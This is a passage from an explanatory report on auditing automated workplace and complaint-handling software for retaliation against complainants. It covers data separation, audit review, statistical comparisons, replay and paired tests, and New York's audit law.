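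Sometimes the program can make the correction without receiving any information about the complaint. The timekeeping system could record interviews, first-aid training, medical appointments and broken equipment all as "unavailable for picking", and pass on only the corrected speed. The scoring program would receive the 100% but not the 16 hours, which could become a proxy for having complained if few other people had so many. Pickers would also have no reason to file groundless complaints, because one whose normal speed is too low would still lose his job.

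The supervisor's rating can't be corrected in the same neutral way. A drop from 4 to 3 may be honest, and it looks suspicious only to someone who knows that the picker had just reported the supervisor. Sending a reviewer every dismissal that depends on a recent rating drop would catch the picker's case without giving the program any information about the report, but the reviewer would still have to know about it.

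US law may give employers a bad reason to keep complaint data from decision-makers. Under *Dominguez*, a company that separates the data and never checks the results can say that its decision-makers didn't know, even if its program is dismissing people for giving interviews. The EU's platform rules don't mention knowledge, so they give companies less reason to separate the data without checking the results.

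### Keeping the complaint field on the audit side

A reasonable compromise is to keep the decision program blind and give the complaint field to a separate audit team. That team can use it to test the program's results across many employees, and to stop a particular decision before it takes effect. For the picker, it might work like this:

1. The scoring program calculates 81 and proposes a dismissal. It stores the inputs and its version number, but doesn't send a letter.
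2. The audit system, which holds the complaint register, finds his report about the racking.
3. A reviewer outside the supervisor's reporting line sees both files. She recalculates the score without the interviews and with the earlier rating, and gets 94.
4. She cancels the dismissal. The manager learns the result but not the reason.

The audit system takes in complaint data and releases only a decision. If the reviewer finds that interviews lower everyone's score, she can also have the formula changed. The audit team needs the authority to make the decision and to have the formula changed, because otherwise it will only record harm that it couldn't prevent.

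The review can reveal who complained. Suppose the program proposes 60 dismissals a year, six of them of complainants. If the reviewer takes only those six, any manager whose case comes back late knows that the employee complained. If she adds 12 other cases at random, a third of the reviewed employees are complainants, so a delay is still a strong hint. Reviewing all 60 and holding every letter for the same number of days prevents managers from identifying complainants this way. That is practical for dismissals but not for a dispatch program that ranks couriers thousands of times a day. There the audit team can only examine results afterwards and correct the rules, so some couriers will lose work before the team finds the problem.

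The audit register is itself dangerous because it lists everyone who has complained. The company can replace names with codes, store the key elsewhere, log every search and delete entries once they can no longer affect a decision or a legal claim. If one person in a small firm handles both complaints and dismissals, the separation won't exist in practice, and an outside reviewer would be safer.

The evidence for these controls is weaker than that from the marketplaces. No employer or insurer seems to have published an experiment like Airbnb's, in which some complainants' data went to an audit team and others' did not. A large employer could run one fairly easily by introducing the audit stage first at a randomly chosen half of its sites. The employer would have to count complaints as well as dismissals, because employees who trusted the new system might complain more.

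## Testing whether complainants are treated worse

An audit team with access to the complaint register can compare what happens to complainants with what happens to everyone else, but the result is hard to interpret because people don't complain at random. A worker whose supervisor is trying to get rid of her has more reason to file a grievance than a colleague who gets on well with his. She is also more likely than that colleague to lose her job, even if she never files one.

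### What to estimate

Suppose a parcel company with 10,000 workers uses software to flag poor performers, and a manager then decides whether to dismiss them. Between January and June, 400 workers filed a complaint. Between July and December, the software flagged 32 of the complainants (8%) and 480 of the other 9,600 workers (5%).

The auditor needs to know how many of the 400 the software would have flagged if they hadn't complained. Let Y(1) be a complainant's actual result, which is 1 if the software flagged her and 0 if it didn't. Let Y(0) be the result she would have had without the complaint. The quantity to estimate is

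effect of complaining = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] among the people who complained

Statisticians call this the average treatment effect on the treated. The average covers only complainants because the auditor wants to know how complaining affected them. The company's records contain Y(1) for all 400 complainants and Y(0) for none, so the auditor has to estimate Y(0) from other data.

The auditor also has to choose which outcome to measure, because a flag harms nobody if managers ignore it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that evaluators should measure how automated systems change decisions and people's lives, not just how well they predict. They cite a pilot study in which caseworkers largely ignored a program that recommended training schemes for jobseekers. The parcel company's auditor should therefore repeat the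 test with dismissals as the outcome, even though there will be fewer to count.

### How certain is a gap of three points?

The raw gap is 8% − 5% = 3 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is

√[0.08 × 0.92 / 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 9,600] ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points

The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.3 to 5.7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. At the other workers' rate of 5%, the software would have flagged 20 of the 400 complainants. It flagged 12 more than that, with an interval of about 1 to 23.

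Now suppose a company has 1,250 workers, 50 of whom complained. Its software flagged four of the 50 and 60 of the other 1,200, so the rates are again 8% and 5%. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference now runs from −4.6 to 10.6 percentage points. If every worker had a 5% chance of being flagged, whether or not they complained, the software would still flag four or more of the 50 complainants about 24% of the time.

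The auditor would need to see seven flags among the 50 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even if the software flagged 8% of complainants over the long run, she would see seven or more only about one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, she would need about 500 complainants. A small employer won't have that many in a decade, so when it reports "no significant difference" it has learned almost nothing. The software's vendor could pool data from 20 such customers to get 1,000 complainants, provided they all use the same version and settings.

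*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, because whoever disputes either one has to produce the evidence. With only 50 complainants, the starting assumption matters more than the data, because whichever side has the burden of proof will fail to meet it. The complainants could have to prove that the software treats them worse or, where the law shifts the burden, the company could have to prove that it doesn't.

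### Why the raw gap misleads

The confidence interval allows only for chance. It doesn't allow for differences between the people who complain and the people who don't. The raw gap is the sum of two parts:

raw gap = effect of complaining + [average Y(0) of complainants − average Y(0) of others]

The part in brackets is the gap that would have existed if nobody had complained. It is positive if people complain when they are already in trouble, but it can be negative if, for example, only workers with secure jobs and good ratings dare to complain. In that case, the software could punish complainants and still flag them no more often than anyone else.

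Many of the best-known figures on retaliation don't separate it from other reasons complainants might be treated worse. Citizens Advice's *Touch and go* reports that tenants in England who formally complained to their council or a redress scheme had a 46% chance of getting a "section 21" notice, which let a landlord evict a tenant without giving a reason, within six months. Tenants with a notice were also five times as likely as others to have complained to the council beforehand. Retaliation probably explains some of these differences, but a landlord who neglects a flat because he plans to sell it may cause both the complaint and the notice.

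Studies of whistleblowers often have no comparison group. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) suffered retaliation. In NYU's *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, which looks at people who reported fraud against the US government, only 21% of cases involved no retaliation by the employer. Both figures come from cases that became public, so they may miss whistleblowers who kept their jobs and got the problem fixed. NYU also traced the careers of 89 whistleblowers and found that for 52% the next job was at least as good as the old one. That result is hard to judge without knowing how other people of the same age and profession fared when they changed jobs.

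### Matching complainants with similar workers

A matched comparison estimates each complainant's Y(0) from workers who resembled her before she complained:

matched estimate = average, over complainants, of [her outcome − the average outcome of her matches]

Suppose the parcel company's auditor matches on whether a worker had received a written warning in the previous year.

| Warning in the previous year | Other workers flagged | Complainants flagged | Expected at the other workers' rate |
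|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 160 of 1,600 (10%) | 22 of 200 (11%) | 20 |
| No | 320 of 8,000 (4%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 8 |
| All | 480 of 9,600 (5%) | 32 of 400 (8%) | 28 |

Half of the complainants had a warning, compared with a sixth of the others. Once the auditor allows for this, the software flagged only four more complainants than expected, and the gap shrinks from three points to one. The interval now runs from about −1.8 to 3.8 points, so the auditor can no longer rule out equal treatment.

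A real auditor would match on many more characteristics, such as job, site, age and past ratings, and would soon run out of exact matches. The usual solution is to calculate each worker's probability of complaining from these characteristics and match people with similar probabilities. *The Army Study to Assess Risk and Resilience in Servicemembers (Army STARRS)* describes a similar method in the US Army's suicide research program. Researchers matched each of 4,238 women soldiers whose records showed a sexual assault with five women who had a similar risk of assault. The odds of a later demotion were 2.1 times as high in the assault group.

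The Army comparison can't show how much retaliation contributed to the demotions, because they could result from the assault, the Army's response to a report, or both. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed records of similar assaults that nobody reported, and such records are inherently rare.

Matching works only if the auditor has measured everything that makes people both more likely to complain and more likely to be flagged. A supervisor's growing dislike of someone, for example, rarely appears in a database. The method also needs comparable workers who didn't complain, and there are none at a depot where everyone signed the same complaint.

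A more avoidable mistake is to match workers on something that happened after the complaint. If supervisors retaliated by giving complainants warnings, and the auditor compared them with other workers who had warnings, the comparison would hide the retaliation because both groups would have warnings. An auditor should therefore match workers using only records from before the complaint, and preferably from before the worker first objected in person, since a supervisor can start retaliating then.

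### Comparing before and after

The second method uses complainants' own past. It compares how their outcomes changed with how other workers' outcomes changed over the same period:

before-and-after estimate = (complainants after − complainants before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose that from July to December of the previous year the software flagged 24 of the same 400 workers (6%) and 480 of the same 9,600 (5%). The estimate is (8 − 6) − (5 − 5) = 2 percentage points. Fixed differences between the groups, such as a tendency to work in tougher jobs, cancel out even if nobody measured them.

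The method assumes that without the complaints both groups would have changed by the same amount. This is doubtful because people often complain at a low point. If their situation was already getting worse, the estimate overstates the harm by including a decline that would have happened anyway. If they were about to recover, it understates the harm. An auditor can check whether the two groups moved in parallel over several earlier periods, but groups that have moved together for years can still diverge when a new manager arrives.

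The most relevant study of this kind is about workplace grievances rather than software. *Behavioral Outcomes of Grievance Activity* (Lewin and Peterson, 1999) followed individual employees at four unionized organizations. It found no significant differences between people who filed grievances and people who didn't, either before or during the grievance process. After the settlement, the filers' performance ratings, attendance and promotion rates fell, and more of them left. The filers' supervisors also did worse than other supervisors.

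The authors think this suggests retribution against both groups, and the lack of an earlier difference supports that interpretation. But they couldn't rule out that the filers' performance really had declined, for instance because losing a grievance had made them care less about the job.

Mistreatment can also reduce someone's earnings whether or not they complain. *The Scarring Effects of Workplace Sexual Harassment* (Chikhale, Duncombe and Larsen, 2025) linked a Danish survey to official earnings records and compared 2,932 responses reporting recent sexual harassment with 99,539 that did not. The harassed workers' earnings fell by around 6%, and by twice as much if they changed employers. The survey question was about harassment, not complaints, so some of these workers may have complained and suffered for it. But a company that compared harassment complainants with people who had never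 been harassed could find a similar loss even if nobody had retaliated.

Complainants are better compared with people who had the same problem and kept quiet. Boswell and Olson-Buchanan (2004), in *Experiencing mistreatment at work*, found no significant difference in withdrawal between employees who filed grievances and those who didn't, after accounting for how mistreated they felt. Withdrawal means pulling back from the job or preparing to leave it, so the study doesn't show that employers treated the two groups equally. But it suggests that an auditor needs to know about unreported mistreatment, which an anonymous staff survey could measure at least at the site level.

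Another solution is to find an event that led more people to complain for reasons unrelated to their own situation. Narayan (2024), in *The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination*, used the US Postal Service's switch from telephone to online discrimination complaints. Sex-based complaints rose sharply in areas with better broadband, but there was no corresponding change in the gaps between men and women in turnover, hiring and promotion. This suggests that women at the Postal Service didn't fare worse as a group, but it isn't a good test of retaliation. If 2% of women complained and complaining raised their chance of leaving by ten percentage points, the departure rate for all women would rise by only 0.2 points.

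### Replaying the decision

The replay test from the earlier examples doesn't need a comparison group. An auditor can average the results of removing the complaint and its proxies from each complainant's data:

replay estimate = average, over complainants, of [decision on the original data − decision on the edited data]

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a test like this for race, sex and age. The test replaces the values in data fields that reveal these characteristics with those of the more favored group, scores the person again and flags any decision that changes. It needs only two runs per person and no knowledge of how the scoring program works.

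Barach also found that ranking cases by how much of the score comes from protected data did worse than chance at finding the decisions that changed, because it ignored how close people were to the cut-off. Suppose the parcel company's software flags anyone below 75. A worker whose score drops from 60 to 40 because of a complaint would have been flagged anyway, but one whose score drops from 76 to 74 is flagged only because of the complaint.

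In a test on US census records, reviewers who checked the 5% of decisions that Barach's method ranked highest would have found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% if they had picked cases by group membership. But the test counted people as harmed if the decision changed in the replay, so it only shows that the method can find what it defines as harm. The test also used an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for a successful job application, because the records contained no real applications.

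Complaint history is in some ways easier to edit than race or sex, because a complaint is a dated event and most workers have none. The auditor can set the number of complaints to zero. Proxies for complaints are harder to edit, because deleting a field such as "HR contacts" also deletes contacts about misconduct, and the replay could then clear someone because those contacts are missing. The auditor also has to keep any correction that the complaint achieved, as the cases of the courier and the disputed debts showed.

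The auditor should remove all the proxies together. Suppose the system flags workers who score below 85. A worker would score 94 without her complaint, but two proxies for it each take off 10 points, leaving her at 74. Removing either proxy alone raises her score only to 84, so she stays flagged, and an auditor who tested the proxies one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Programs that rank people against each other need extra care in testing. If the software always flags the lowest 500 workers, clearing one complainant pushes someone else onto the list. The auditor then has to rerun the whole ranking, and she may get different results if she edits one complainant's record than if she edits all 400.

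### If the replay clears 12 of the 32

Suppose the parcel company's auditor replays the 32 flagged complainants and the program no longer flags 12 of them. For those 12, the complaint data were a but-for cause of the flag. This is stronger evidence than the group comparison, which also found 12 extra flags but couldn't show which complainants received them. Both figures are 12 by coincidence. The matched comparison found only four extra flags, but its interval extends to about 15, so it doesn't contradict the replay.

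The replay doesn't prove that any of the 12 lost their job because they complained. If a manager dismissed one of them, the auditor has to find out whether the manager relied on the flag or had already decided to dismiss her for another reason, such as theft.

The auditor should also replay the cases of the 368 complainants whom the software didn't flag. Some may have avoided a flag because they complained, for example if the software postpones flags while an investigation is open. If two did, the net effect is (12 − 2) / 400 = 2.5 percentage points. Counting only the 12 who were harmed would exaggerate the effect on complainants as a group, but each of the 12 can still complain of what happened to them.

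The other 20 flags may also be connected to the complaints, because the replay keeps every input the auditor didn't edit, including any ratings a supervisor lowered in revenge. Suppose five of the 20 workers had reported their supervisor and then received lower ratings from him. If the auditor restores their earlier ratings, the program clears three of them. Those three flags depended on the lower ratings, but the auditor would need evidence about the supervisor to tell whether he was retaliating or their work had got worse. For others among the 20, the complaint may have lowered the score without changing the result, which could still matter under a contributing-factor test.

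Barach acknowledges the same weakness in his method, which can't detect the influence of proxies that nobody has listed. An auditor can search for proxies with a second model, as described earlier, but no search can show that a rating was dishonest.

If the program uses a language model, random variation may account for some of the cleared cases. If a second run on unedited data clears three of the 32, about three of the 12 cleared cases may be due to chance. Testing only flagged cases adds to this problem, because random changes can then only clear people. The auditor should run each version of each file many times. If the program flags a worker in 18 of 20 runs with her complaint and in 4 of 20 without it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

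### Test complaints in pairs

The last method tests how software sorts complaints, where there are no non-complainants to compare. The auditor submits pairs of complaints that are identical except for the sender's complaint history:

paired estimate = (pairs in which the repeat complainant does worse − pairs in which the first-time complainant does worse) / all pairs

Suppose an auditor tests 200 pairs. The software gives both complaints the same priority in 176 pairs, the repeat complainant a lower priority in 18, and the first-time complainant a lower priority in six. The estimated effect of complaint history is (18 − 6) / 200, or 6 percentage points. If history made no difference, the 24 unequal pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

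Medical researchers have published several tests like this on language models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) switched the patient's sex and measured how often the urgency rating changed. It assumed in advance that up to 5% of ratings might change at random, and all five models exceeded that figure. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash each changed about 12% of ratings, but DeepSeek's changes put women at a disadvantage much more consistently. An auditor who reports only how often ratings change would miss this difference. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) found that asking models to reason step by step consistently reduced bias in the models that had little of it to begin with.

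The closest parallel to complaint history is a patient's record of earlier emergency visits. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested this along with characteristics such as race, language and housing. When the file mentioned several recent visits, a specially trained version of the model Qwen2.5 changed its urgency rating in 7.1% of cases, usually to a less urgent one. The rating changed almost as often, in 6.25% of cases, when the file said that the patient spoke English, again mostly downward. Much of the apparent penalty for repeat visits could therefore come from adding any detail at all. A test of complaint software should include a similar control, such as an irrelevant sentence about the sender's bus route.

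A difference in treatment isn't always unfair. A doctor may learn something about a patient's illness from several recent visits, and a third report of the same faulty brake should move up the queue. The auditor has to decide beforehand which differences would be acceptable.

None of these audits tested whether people are treated worse after they complain, and possibly no published audit of an automated system has. The medical tests show that the method is practical, but they don't measure how often complaint software penalizes repeat complainants.

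Paired tests also need realistic complaints. Invented complaints tend to be clearer than real ones, so it is better to take closed complaints, remove the names and change only the complainant's history. The auditor should run the tests on a copy of the system, because fake complaints in a live channel waste investigators' time and an outsider may have to lie to submit one, for example on the CFPB's portal. The tests cover only triage, so they can't show what happens to the complainant six months later.

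### What auditors need to see

The four methods need different data:

| Method | Linked personal records | Access to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Matched comparison | Complaint dates, outcomes, and earlier ratings and warnings | No |
| Before-and-after comparison | Complaint dates, and outcomes from both periods | No |
| Replay test | Complaint dates and the inputs for each decision | Yes, to the version that made the decision |
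| Paired test complaints | None if the complaints are invented | Yes, to the triage program |

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least have black-box access, meaning they can run a program on inputs of their choice and see the results. This lets a company keep its code secret and lets the auditor attribute any difference in results to the program itself. Black-box access is enough for the paired test, but for a replay the auditor also needs the old inputs and logs of which fields the program read. It can't reveal what the developers intended, as Cen and Alur point out, so it wouldn't settle a claim that requires proof of motive.

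The linked records are harder to obtain because joining the complaint register to the personnel data conflicts with confidentiality. But without them, nobody can check whether complainants lost their jobs.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) reviewed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and found that all of them had some way to give auditors confidential information. Outside auditors of AI, by contrast, have struggled to get access. A company could let an auditor study complaint records on the company's computers, with codes instead of names, and take away only totals.

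Even totals can identify people. If a depot had one complainant and the report shows that the software flagged 100% of complainants there, everyone at the depot will know it flagged her. The auditor can leave out groups smaller than ten, for example, but then the report won't cover small sites, where a complainant is easiest to recognize.

The auditor could also check the company's own test without seeing the records. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) prefer this arrangement, partly because an auditor who runs a test may be less critical of it, though their organization is paid to conduct such audits. They admit that direct testing is a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. A mixed approach seems sensible for complaint data. The company's audit team would do the full comparison, and the outside auditor would recalculate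 a random sample of cases under a confidentiality agreement.

The test misses anonymous complainants, because nobody can link their reports to their records. If 100 of them are among the parcel company's 9,600 "other" workers, they will hardly change that group's rate. But people who expect retaliation are the most likely to stay anonymous, so the 400 named complainants may be those who had less to fear.

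### Why New York's audit law doesn't cover complainants

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known law that requires tests of employment software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. Employers may not use an automated employment decision tool without a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor, and they must publish a summary of the audit (DCWP, 2023).

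The law covers only hiring and promotion, so it doesn't apply to the parcel company's software, which flags people for dismissal. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits also measure only one kind of bias, disparate impact, and only by race and gender. A promotion program could reject every worker who had filed a grievance and still get a perfect result, as long as complainants had the same mix of race and gender as everyone else.

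Adding complainants to the list of groups wouldn't be enough. The audits report impact ratios, which divide one group's rate of success by that of the most successful group. Under the four-fifths rule, a common US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. At the parcel company, 92% of complainants and 95% of other workers were not flagged, so the ratio is 0.92 / 0.95 = 0.97. This is well above 0.8, even though complainants were 60% more likely to be flagged (8% compared with 5%). For rare harms such as dismissal, an audit has to compare the rates of harm as well. An impact ratio also doesn't adjust for the trouble that led people to complain.

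Enforcement is another weakness. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" and criticized how DCWP handles complaints about these tools, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Employers may take a new duty to test for retaliation lightly if the city doesn't enforce the tests it already requires.

Other laws are no more specific. Cen and Alur summarize seven legal or proposed audit requirements, including the GDPR's impact assessments and a Canadian government questionnaire with 51 questions about risk. None of the summaries mentions complainants, though some of the requirements are broad enough for an auditor to include them. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), but workers can't tell from this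 notice how the software treats people who complain.

New York may learn more from the City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. If the researchers can link complaint records to the tools' decisions at a few large employers, they could run the comparisons that Local Law 144 leaves out.
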